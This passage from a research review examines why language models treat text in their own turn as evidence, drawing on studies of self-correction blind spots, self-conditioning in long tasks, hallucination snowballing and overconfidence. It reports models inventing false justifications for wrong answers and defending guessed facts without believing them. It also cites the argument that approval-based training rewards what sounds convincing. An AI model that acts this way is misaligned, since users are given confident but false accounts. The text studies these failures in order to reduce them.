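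Chen, Chen and colleagues summarised the history for their models as only the number of pulls and the average reward for each lever, which leaves no repeated string to copy. A model can still infer from the counts which lever the player preferred, so a deluded model should favour a lever with many pulls even if its average is poor. They did not test for this, and the rise in greedy choices is not evidence of it, because the greedy choice is the lever with the highest average.

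Experimenters could also change what the prompt says about the player. A model that draws inferences from the player's knowledge should follow the counts if the prompt says the player knew the payouts, and ignore them if it says a coin chose the levers. A model that only copies should follow the counts about equally in both cases. A direct test of residual delusion needs to check whether the model treats its own sampled choices more like the informed player's than the coin's.

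The fall from 70% to 35% is good evidence that reward on a model's own samples weakens a harmful response to repeated actions. Schmied and colleagues recorded choices but not the payouts the models expected, and their histories came from a random player, so the fall could reflect less copying, less delusion or some of each. The difference between the 2B and 27B models suggests that less copying accounts for much of it.

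## Models reading their own mistakes

Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2 a history of a random player's button presses. Other researchers have planted mistakes in a model's history to see whether the model corrects them or builds on them. They know the right answer and where the error is, so the result is easy to score. A model that treats its own turn as written by an informed author should tend to accept the mistake.

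### One error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same error in two ways. In the internal condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's turn already begins with the prefill "The answer is 3", which the model has to continue. In the external condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. A model that corrects the user must have the knowledge to correct itself, so Tsui measures how far it falls short of doing so:

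blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's turn)

Each P is the share of samples in which the model reaches the right final answer. A blind spot of 1 means that the model sometimes recovers from the user's error but never from its own. A blind spot of 0 means that the model does equally well whichever turn contains the error, and a negative value means that it does better when the error is in its own turn. If a model never recovers from the user's error, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.

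The test used 14 open non-reasoning models and three datasets of increasing difficulty. These are the average accuracies, including a third condition in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after an error in the model's turn:

| Dataset | Planted error | Items | Model's turn | User's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | Wrong answer to a trivial question | 286 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
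| GSM8K-SC | Reasoning mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into a worked solution | 1,313 | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | Genuine mistake from a language model's solution | 448 | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, but the models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, whereas Qwen3-14B in non-thinking mode recovered from 0.4%. Two closed Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, also had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%, respectively. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, recovered from 91.6% of the GSM8K-SC errors in its own turn and 88.9% of those in the user's turn.

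### What closes the gap

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

Supervised fine-tuning also closed much of the gap. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 traces from reasoning models, which often make a mistake and then correct it. This cut the blind spot by 76.0%, although more than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics. The 76.0% figure slightly exaggerates the improvement, because the model also became worse at correcting errors in the user's turn on two of the three datasets. On GSM8K-SC, its accuracy on those errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which by itself makes the blind spot smaller. But most of the improvement is real, because its accuracy on errors in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

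DeepSeek's R1-Distill models show the same effect on a larger scale. DeepSeek made them from Llama models by supervised fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning traces. The two that Tsui tested had blind spots 84.1% smaller on average than those of the ordinary Llama models used for comparison.

A model can therefore lose most of its blind spot without any reward on its own samples. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly, because it helped train the reasoning models that wrote the traces. Unlike most human writing, those traces begin before the answer has been worked out and include the mistakes made along the way. A model trained to imitate them sees many statements in the assistant's turn that prove false a few lines later, so it has less reason to treat such statements as coming from someone who already knew the answer.

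Qwen3 shows that reinforcement learning is not sufficient either. Its thinking and non-thinking modes share weights, and the chat template selects between them. Tsui notes that the Qwen3 models had GRPO training followed by more fine-tuning to combine the two modes, yet the non-thinking mode still has the blind spot. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% accuracy in non-thinking mode and 89.4% in thinking mode. Adding "Wait" raised non-thinking accuracy to 79.3%.

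There are at least two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have corrected the fault only in the kind of context it covered, as the coverage condition would predict, or the later fine-tuning may have brought the fault back. Either way, we can't tell from a model's training history alone how it will treat an error in its own turn.

Tsui also recorded the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of each planted error, once with the error in the model's own turn and once with it in the user's, and averaged the difference. Subtracting this average during generation should make the model process an error in its own turn more like one in the user's. For Llama on GSM8K-SC, this raised accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size left it at 1.9%. The subtraction closed only part of the gap, since accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in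 the user's turn.

"Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it appears to work through a different mechanism. Tsui suggests that it relies on pretraining text in which such words come before a writer reconsiders something.

### Why the blind spot does not measure delusion

A model that conditions on everything in its context will probably also accept a false statement from the user. The blind spot compares how the model handles errors in the user's turn and in its own, so it doesn't measure any tendency to accept errors from both. A model that accepted nine out of ten errors from either speaker would have a blind spot of 0.

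The gap must therefore come from some difference between the turns, and post-training data is an obvious candidate for the cause. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several datasets for supervised fine-tuning. In the ordinary instruction datasets, the median response contained none, and the 95th-percentile response contained only one. In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Ordinary instruction data thus contains few examples of an assistant correcting itself.

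A model could learn from such data either a belief that text in the assistant's turn is nearly always right or a habit of stopping or moving on after giving an answer. Only the belief would be a delusion. The trivial questions help to separate the two because the model already knows the answers. Suppose a model puts the odds that 1 + 1 is 2 rather than 3 at 9,999 to 1. If it then reads "The answer is 3" as the words of someone who is right 99% of the time, the odds fall by a factor of 99, to about 101 to 1 in favour of 2. No plausible amount of trust in the text explains why Qwen3-14B recovered from only 0.4% of such errors, but a habit of stopping or moving on easily does.

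"Wait" might work by interrupting a habit or by serving as evidence that the author has noticed a mistake, and its effect alone does not show which. If a model treats the word as evidence, it should reconsider its answer whether or not the answer is wrong. Every item in the three datasets contains an error, so the benchmark cannot show how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a correct answer.

The two conditions differ in where the model must make the correction, as well as in the error's supposed author. When the error is in the user's message, the model begins a new turn, where a correction is a natural reply. When the error is in the model's own turn, it has to break off what it was writing to correct it. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the speaker's role from the position of the turn, and limits the claims to conversational role, not authorship.

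Even a sound model could have a blind spot. Suppose a model's own answers are right 95% of the time and the answers that users ask about are right 60% of the time. The model has an imperfect check that flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. After a flag, the user's answer has a 14% chance of being right, so the model should replace it. Its own answer still has a 68% chance, so it should keep it. If every answer in a test is wrong, this model will correct 90% of the user's errors and none of its own, for a blind spot of 1. (This can't excuse the failures on trivial questions, where a check should almost never be wrong.)

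The blind spot is good evidence that models respond differently to the same words depending on which turn the words appear in, but weak evidence about what the models believe.

### A running sum with planted errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies how errors accumulate over many turns. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns an integer from −99 to 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. The user names one word per turn, and the model replies with the running total of the values. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. Each turn requires only a lookup and an addition, so the model doesn't need outside knowledge or a plan.

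Most of the models made almost no mistakes on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, had a less than even chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes, the growing context and the errors already in it.

To separate the effect of length from that of past errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with an artificial history containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, any decline since the first turn must come from length. Larger models declined less in this condition, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell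 for even the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when they reasoned step by step before answering. Asking a model to check its earlier total on each turn gave mixed results, partly because models made new mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns did help, because fewer old errors remained in its context.

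The Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every answer in the history was wrong.

### Why old errors might cause new ones

The theory can explain this if the latent variable is the writer's competence. In human text, the same person usually writes a whole list, so early mistakes predict later ones. A model that conditions on early mistakes infers a careless writer and continues in the same way. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar, a drift toward a personality that makes errors.

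A calculation with invented numbers shows how much one error can lower the chance that the next entry is right. Suppose 95% of writers are careful and get 99% of entries right, while the rest are careless and get 50% right. Before any errors, the chance that the next entry is right is about 97%. An error is 50 times as likely from a careless writer, so a single one lowers the probability that the writer is careful from 95% to about 28%, and the chance that the next entry is right falls to about 64%. If the error were an intervention, it would not be evidence about the writer, and the chance would stay at 97%. Even if a model had made the errors itself, learning that it was unreliable at this task would be a reason to take more care.

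Unlike the frequency bias in Gemma 2, self-conditioning did not fade in larger models, as this account would predict.

A simpler explanation is that wrong totals make the task ambiguous. After an incorrect total, the model could add the next value to that total or return to the true one. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as accurate if the model updates the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so a model that recovered the true total would be marked wrong. A non-thinking model is unlikely to add up 100 values in one step, but its predictions might be split between two conflicting totals, which would also lower its accuracy.

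### One wrong number in a counter

Serval (2026) followed up this work in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* with a task that separates several kinds of error. On each step, Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode receives a record and writes one line with a count of the records so far, the record's code and the sum of two numbers. If the code has appeared before, the model must report a duplicate instead. The model's lines go back into its context. Without intervention, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

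Serval then changed one of the model's lines about 100 steps into each run, making its count 10 too high. A careful reader could have noticed the count jump by 11 in a single step. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

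This resembles a delusion, since the model continued from a false statement in its own voice. But Serval points out that the task asks the model to carry the previous count forward. The model might treat the previous number as authoritative, apply a rule of adding one, or continue a visible pattern. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Another of Serval's experiments shows that an outside correction does not always override a model's own record. Irrelevant text before every message made the counter fail in 15 of 20 runs. In a second set of runs, the model received one reminder of the true count, just after its first counting error. Fifteen of these runs had an error. In five of them, the count never became right again. In eight, it stayed right for at least five steps, but four of those eight later went wrong. A reminder before every message prevented all counting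 errors, while neutral text of the same length did not.

The same data allow a rough check of the careless-writer explanation. In one set of 20 runs with irrelevant text, 5,072 of the 8,000 lines contained a wrong count. If the model had inferred that the writer was careless, it should also have made more mistakes in the codes and sums, but its error rate on those was 0.58%, compared with 0.77% without the irrelevant text. On a second machine, the results were compatible with an increase of up to 62%, so Serval does not claim that the rate was unaffected. Even a 62% increase would be far smaller than the damage to the counter. One weakness of this check is that a count that is consistently off by one still looks orderly and may not suggest carelessness.

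### What thinking changes besides training

The result for thinking models is the best evidence in these experiments that reinforcement learning helps. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim to get the task right instead of continuing the context. The effect may also come from the format, which removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more independently. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

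The second explanation has some support. Hiding old turns also helped non-thinking models, and switching thinking off brings self-conditioning back in models with the same training. Time to reason is probably not enough by itself, because Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step still self-conditioned. But the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 tests also differed in format. Gemma 3 stopped reasoning unless its history contained earlier reasoning, so the researchers had to leave that reasoning in, whereas they removed it for the Qwen3 thinking models.

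A thinking model that ignored its earlier answers would have to recompute the total from the words and the dictionary. Under the stated definition of turn accuracy, that total would count as an error whenever the previous answer was wrong. The thinking models' accuracy did not fall, so either this test was scored differently or the models used the previous total without mentioning it. If they used it, they were still relying on their own text and had only stopped making additional mistakes.

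### What a planted error leaves out

Both experiments use text that the model did not sample. A well-trained model would almost never write that 1 + 1 is 3, so even perfect training on its own outputs might not teach it to correct such a prefill. Conversely, a model that can recognise a prefill as text it did not write might correct it while still treating its own guesses as evidence.

A planted error is also easier to detect than a natural one. The gap in knowledge that causes a model's mistake often keeps the model from noticing it, whereas a planted mistake need not involve such a gap. Tsui therefore chose planted errors to test whether a model uses knowledge it certainly has. As Tsui acknowledges, the 64.5% figure therefore does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

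Tsui also collected errors that three models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and dataset. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. But the comparison is one-sided, because Tsui selected only errors that the models had not corrected in their own turn, which set the catch rate there at zero. The models might have succeeded nearly as often on a second attempt at the same question without seeing their error. Tsui would need to test this before attributing the catches to the change of speaker.

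### Correcting mistakes the model did make

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared supervised and reinforcement learning on a model's own mistakes. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems twice. Before the second attempt, they told the model that its solution might contain an error, but not whether it did. Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning to train the model on both attempts. They compared it with Pair-SFT, which fine-tunes the same base model on its wrong solutions paired with correct ones.

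| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before SCoRe training, the model changed 30% of its correct solutions to wrong ones and corrected only about 10% of its wrong ones. The instruction probably encouraged it to change its answers, but a model that trusted its own text too much should have kept them anyway. After training, it changed only about 2% of its correct solutions to wrong ones and corrected 14.5% of its wrong ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning when to keep an answer. A model that learned to read its own text as a record of what it knew should change in this way.

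The source of the mistakes a model trained on made a large difference. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts from the original model, but worse at correcting its own new ones. On programming tasks, testing only on another model's errors would have missed the difference between Pair-SFT and SCoRe. Pair-SFT repaired another model's programs almost as well as SCoRe, with 59.8% right compared with 60.6%. But when the models revised their own programs, accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points with SCoRe and fell by 1.8 with Pair-SFT.

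Reinforcement learning did not automatically produce self-correction. A model trained on a single attempt scored 2.4 points lower on its second attempt than on its first. When Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, the model soon stopped changing its answers. They explain that a model can earn the same reward on the training problems by learning to correct itself or by improving its first answer and then repeating it. The reward does not favor either strategy, as in the betting game where a wrong bet lost only 0.5.

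SCoRe therefore changes the training in two ways. The first stage rewards the second attempt while a KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the base model's, so the model practices revising imperfect answers. The second stage gives the second attempt a bonus proportional to its improvement over the first and penalizes changes from right to wrong. Removing either change cut the gain between attempts from 4.4 points to between 2 and 3.

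Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, try to explain why reinforcement learning succeeds where supervised training fails. They divide a model's behaviour into producing an answer and deciding whether to keep it. Rewarding the final result trains both, but they argue that supervised training mostly trains the answer, which has far more tokens, and leaves the decision undertrained. In their arithmetic experiments, the advantage of reinforcement learning came mainly from better decisions.

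Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kang and colleagues (2025) that seems to contradict the success of fine-tuning in *Self-Correction Bench*. Models changed a wrong answer to a right one only 3–5% of the time, regardless of how many corrections the supervised data contained. The results probably differ because Kang and colleagues studied answers the models had reached themselves, while the benchmark planted errors that the models could often recognise. Fine-tuning can teach a model to write "Wait" and check its answer, but checking helps only if the model can recognise the error.

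Later comparisons mostly favour reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trained a model to correct its own hallucinations. In one setting, supervised fine-tuning beat the base model by 8 percentage points but was more than 15 points worse than reinforcement learning. The supervised result came from a single seed and an incomplete evaluation. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that GRPO alone did not teach models to correct their own wrong solutions in Korean. The paper attributes this to weak reasoning in that language.

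Supervised training can also work if it uses the model's own mistakes. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own failed attempts, each followed by a successful revision. The gain from revising rose from 1.1% to 5.0% on the 2024 AIME. The model knew the outcome when it revised, so the result shows that it used feedback better but doesn't show that it could better tell when to doubt itself. The difference is also uncertain because the test had only 30 questions.

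## Guessed facts that the model goes on to defend

Douglas and colleagues show how the delusion could arise in a language model with an example in which a user asks who wrote a research paper. The model lacks this information, so it samples a plausible surname, Maxwell, and its context now names Maxwell as the author. If the model treats the name as if someone who knew the answer had written it, it will assign Maxwell a higher probability and generate later sentences that assume Maxwell is the author. They did not test the example on a language model.

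The effect could be large. Suppose 20 people are equally likely to have written a paper, and training text that names the author is right 95% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other 19. Conditioning on the name "Maxwell" raises the probability that he wrote the paper from 5% to 95%. If the model treats the name as an intervention, the probability stays at 5%.

The model could have avoided the problem at three points. It could have answered "I don't know" instead of guessing. After guessing, it could have kept its probability for Maxwell at 5% instead of becoming overconfident. When the user questioned the name, it could have admitted the guess instead of defending it. These failures can occur separately. For example, if raters preferred consistent replies, a model might defend a name even though it assigns that name a low probability.

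### Imitation as training in guessing

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up. The Decoder describes his example, a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, paired with the answer "Solo". Fine-tuning on this example teaches the model to give answers it knows if it learned the fact in pretraining, but otherwise teaches it to answer without knowing.

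Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argues that the people who write supervised examples can't see what the model knows, so they can't limit the questions to facts it has learned or put "I don't know" in the right places. Reinforcement learning doesn't require them to, because the model answers from its own knowledge and its invented answers usually score badly, so it gradually learns to answer when it knows and abstain when it doesn't. Schulman similarly argues that supervised examples can show a model how to express uncertainty or admit an error, and reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so.

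This is the confound from the box game, with the demonstrator's knowledge as θ. The person who wrote "Solo" knew the answer, just as the expert knew where the prize was, but the example doesn't show that the answer depended on that knowledge. Schulman's argument is mainly about the decision to guess. But the model also learns from the same examples that names in the assistant's turn are nearly always right, so it may treat a name it has just made up as right too.

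The demonstrator can also be another model. Goldberg points out that a model trained to copy GPT's answers will learn to make up facts when GPT knew the answer and it does not. It may also learn to abstain on questions that it could have answered but GPT could not.

The argument depends on a model having some internal sign of whether it knows an answer. Schulman thought that models did, at least for simple questions. Lecture slides from Stanford summarise supporting evidence from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models were better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right.

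Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights might simply teach it that the film is called *Solo*. Goldberg had already accepted that a model might memorise individual answers, but fine-tuning is meant to teach behaviour that carries over to new questions, and here the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The second objection was that supervised models invented facts less often than RLHF models in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters.

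Schulman's argument could still be right even if RLHF did make that model worse, because his argument requires a reward that depends on the truth. He acknowledged that OpenAI's reward model predicted only which of two answers a person would prefer, not how much more correct the preferred answer was. He also said that human approval depends on "what's convincing, what sounds right".

### Which scoring rules make guessing pay

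The usual RLVR reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". For example, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average.

Now let a wrong answer score −1, and let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Answering earns

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

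which is positive only when p is above one half. The guess with a 5% chance loses 0.9 on average, so a model trained on this rule should learn to say that it doesn't know who wrote the paper.

Goldberg suggests a high score for right answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for wrong answers, but warns that such a reward is hard to get right. With scores of 1, 0.2 and −2, for example, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above about 73%. If the penalty is too large, the model will withhold answers that are probably right. Goldberg also notes that a model that never writes "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so training may need to begin with some supervised examples of abstaining.

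A penalty for wrong answers still mainly trains the decision to guess. Suppose two models each give Maxwell a 60% chance of being the right answer before they respond. Both should name him, and both get an average reward of 0.2. After writing the name, one model still gives him 60%, while the other treats its own answer as evidence and gives him 95%. If the episode ends there, this difference doesn't affect the reward, so training cannot correct it. The penalty helps indirectly, because a model that guesses less often has fewer guesses that it could later treat as evidence.

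Scoring every claim in a longer answer can let training act on the belief itself. Suppose the model could add that the paper grew out of Maxwell's doctoral thesis, which has a 70% chance of being true if Maxwell wrote the paper and is false otherwise. The claim has a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance of being true, so the sound model leaves it out. The deluded model uses 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67%, and includes the claim, losing 0.16 on average. Reinforcement learning would discourage this, provided someone checks the added claim.

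A reward for the model's reply to "Are you sure?" could also correct the belief, if the penalty for defending a wrong name put the break-even point between 60% and 95% confidence. Suppose defending a right name scores 1, defending a wrong one scores −4 and withdrawing the name scores 0. Defending the name then has a positive expected score only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. The sound model therefore withdraws the name, while the deluded model defends it and loses 1 point on average.

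### False reasons for wrong answers

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied what models write after a wrong answer. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions that are hard for models to answer without working through several steps. In one set they asked whether a number was prime, in another whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and in the third whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 39.9% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%.

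Whenever the models gave a wrong answer, they went on to justify it. GPT-4, for instance, claimed that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues asked each model about its own false claims in a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67.4% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87.0%. The researchers call this hallucination snowballing, in which a model commits to an early mistake and then makes further mistakes that it would not otherwise make.

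The delusion would produce this pattern. If someone who knows says that a number isn't prime, it must have a factor, and all that remains is to find it. A model that treats its own "No" as coming from someone who knows will look for a plausible factor instead of checking whether there is one.

However, the model may write a factor simply because explanations of this kind usually contain one. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to word associations, which strengthen when a context contains a false premise or repeats a wrong answer. In its example, mentioning *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely. Neither mechanism requires the model to infer anything about the author of its text. The recognition rates are also hard to interpret, because the claims the models had to check were false. A model that tends to answer "No" would seem to recognise its mistakes, and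 the same tendency would have caused the original errors on the prime numbers.

Asking the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on the prime number questions and 30% on the flight questions. But when GPT-4 still gave a wrong answer, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

Both models are now old, but the result suggests one way reinforcement learning on reasoning could help. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, so they should less often have to justify an answer chosen in the first word. They could still treat a guess made partway through their reasoning as established fact.

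### False claims in long answers

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how unsupported claims accumulate in newer open models, including Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In the 0.6B model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8B model, the ratio was 1.71.

This could mean that one invented claim leads to the next, but gaps in a model's knowledge would produce the same pattern. Suppose half of an answer covers a person's early life, where 10% of the model's claims are false, and the other half covers a later career, where 60% are false. Even if no claim affects another, a claim is about twice as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, because a false claim probably comes from the second half, and so does the claim that follows it. Chakrabarti compared only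 answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which controls for the difficulty of the whole topic but not for differences within it.

Chakrabarti also concludes that larger models are less reliable, because their share of unsupported claims grows faster over the course of an answer. On the LongFact++ benchmark, this share started at 63% for the smallest Qwen3 model and at 11% for the largest, with relative increases of 14% and 153%. These relative increases exaggerate the difference because the starting values are so far apart. In percentage points, the share rose by 15 to 23 for every model from 1.7B upwards, and the rise did not grow with model size. The largest model ended at about 28%, compared with 72% for the smallest. The share could also rise within an answer because models state the best-known facts first.

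In another experiment, Chakrabarti adjusted a model's next-token probabilities wherever they differed sharply from a stronger model's. The adjustment reduced the spread of the disagreement across possible tokens but kept its average the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. Applying the adjustment only between one unsupported claim and the next prevented 21–60% of the second claims. What the model writes between claims therefore affects whether the second one appears. But the adjustment uses the stronger model's knowledge at every token it changes, so it might help just as much even if the weaker model never treated its guesses as evidence.

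At the first unsupported claim, the model's uncertainty about the next token rose, then fell by half within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy, which is how much a model's possible answers differ in meaning. In a run of unsupported claims, it was 28–34% lower for later claims than for the first.

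A deluded model would behave like this, uncertain when it guesses and more confident when it builds on the guess. But a sound model would also become more confident after naming a person, because it would have fewer choices left to make. The result does show that a detector relying on the model's own uncertainty is more likely to catch the initial guess than the claims that follow from it.

### When a model sees its own answer again

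Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested how seeing its own answer affects a model's final answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions with two options each, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. On the next turn, they either showed the model its answer or replaced it with "xx". They also gave it either no advice or advice from a fictional second model whose accuracy they stated, then asked for a final answer.

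Across all types of advice, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see that answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. With no advice and its answer in view, it never changed its answer, and its average confidence was 0.210 higher than the evidence justified. When its answer was hidden, the excess was only 0.001.

Seeing its first answers should not make a model more confident on average, because about three in four of them are right whether or not it sees them. If the tested model's average confidence started at about 75%, a rise of 21 percentage points takes it to 96%, which changes the odds from 3:1 to 24:1. An increase that large would normally require evidence from an independent source that was right 89% of the time. Even counting its own knowledge twice would raise the model's odds only to 9:1.

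Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the probability of each option after the words "My final answer is:". They first rescaled the probabilities to match the model's accuracy, which turned a raw probability of 98% into about 76%. However, a higher probability for the first answer on the second turn may not reflect greater confidence, because a tendency to repeat earlier text would also raise it.

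Three further experiments tested possible explanations:

- To test for copying, they asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answer, so it wasn't just copying what it saw.
- To test whether text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights, they invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed its answer less often when it could see it, 17.2% of the time compared with 33.2%.
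- To test whether the source mattered, they told the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with changes 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

The model got only about 76% of the questions about invented cities right, so it wasn't reading the list reliably and may still have been guessing on some. Although a model that can see θ should not need its own answer as evidence, the invented cities may therefore be weaker evidence against the delusion than they seem.

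The experiment on the answer's source is the most informative. Gemma gave weight to its own answer and almost none to another model's. A sound model would do the reverse, because another model's answer would be new evidence, while its own adds nothing to knowledge it can still retrieve. Gemma's behaviour fits a delusion learned from fine-tuning examples in which informed people wrote the assistant's turns, but it also fits a learned preference for consistency. Kumaran and colleagues favour a drive for self-consistency as the explanation. They also suggest that the model uses the visible answer in place of the evidence that produced it, which is close to the mistake that Ortega and colleagues describe.

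The same model gave too much weight to opposing advice. A model should switch answers only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma still switched half the time at 77% confidence when the advice was 50% accurate, at 92% when it was 60% accurate, and at 96% when it was 70% accurate. On average, it changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as opposing advice justified, compared with 1.10 times for supporting advice.

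After opposing advice, the model's confidence was 0.30 too low when its answer was hidden and 0.086 too high when its answer was visible. A model that responds fairly sensibly to a correction may therefore be giving too much weight to both the advice and its own answer, with the two errors partly cancelling.

The bias also appeared in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model. Kumaran and colleagues could not obtain o1-preview's token probabilities, so for that model they measured only whether it kept its answers. Reinforcement learning did not remove the bias from o1-preview. The training may have weakened it, but they did not test any model before and after reinforcement learning.

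### Defending an answer without believing it

A model may stand by its answer that Maxwell wrote the paper without believing it. To separate standing by an answer from believing it, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer a question and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer and chose whether to give it to a fictional user or say "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they stated their confidence.

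In four non-reasoning models, stated confidence poorly predicted whether an answer was correct. With verbal labels, a correct answer had a 53–65% chance of receiving higher confidence than an incorrect one, compared with 50% for random guessing. Token probabilities did better, at 62–80%. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 13 percentage points with labels and 20 with numbers. For token probabilities, the difference was about 2 points.

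This could happen even if stated confidence measured only belief, because a model might commit to every answer above some level of confidence. To test for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, but it was hardly better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right. In four reasoning models, stated confidence was also more closely linked to commitment than to correctness. Rewarding a model based on its stated confidence might therefore change how firmly it defends an answer more than it changes the model's estimate that the answer is right.

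RLHF could produce this kind of defence without any delusion. If raters can't check who wrote the paper, they may prefer a reply that gives reasons for Maxwell to one that admits the name was a guess. They may also prefer a reply that agrees with the user. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have made models too deferential, which would explain why Gemma gave in so easily to opposing advice. Their experiments do not measure what raters prefer, so a preference for consistency among raters is only a possible cause of defended guesses.

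### Which failures reinforcement learning reduces

Reinforcement learning has the best record of getting models to revise their answers appropriately when the reward depends on it. SCoRe did this for mathematics solutions, and *Features as Rewards* did it for invented facts. These results show that models can learn to abandon bad answers, but they don't show whether a model had become overconfident in a bad answer after writing it.

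The evidence on guessing is weaker. Reinforcement learning can reduce wrong answers by improving a model's skill, as it did for first attempts in SCoRe, without teaching the model to abstain when it doesn't know. The scoring rules show that a penalty for wrong answers should teach it to abstain, but the InstructGPT comparison shows that RLHF with an ordinary preference reward may not teach this.

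No comparable demonstration exists for overconfidence after a guess. *The Illusion of Certainty* found that models trained with GRPO were still poorly calibrated, but it measured confidence at the end of an answer, so it can't show how much of that confidence came from the model reading its own words. Kumaran and colleagues did isolate the effect of seeing an answer, and they found that o1-preview still held on to answers it could see.

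## An experiment to measure what remains

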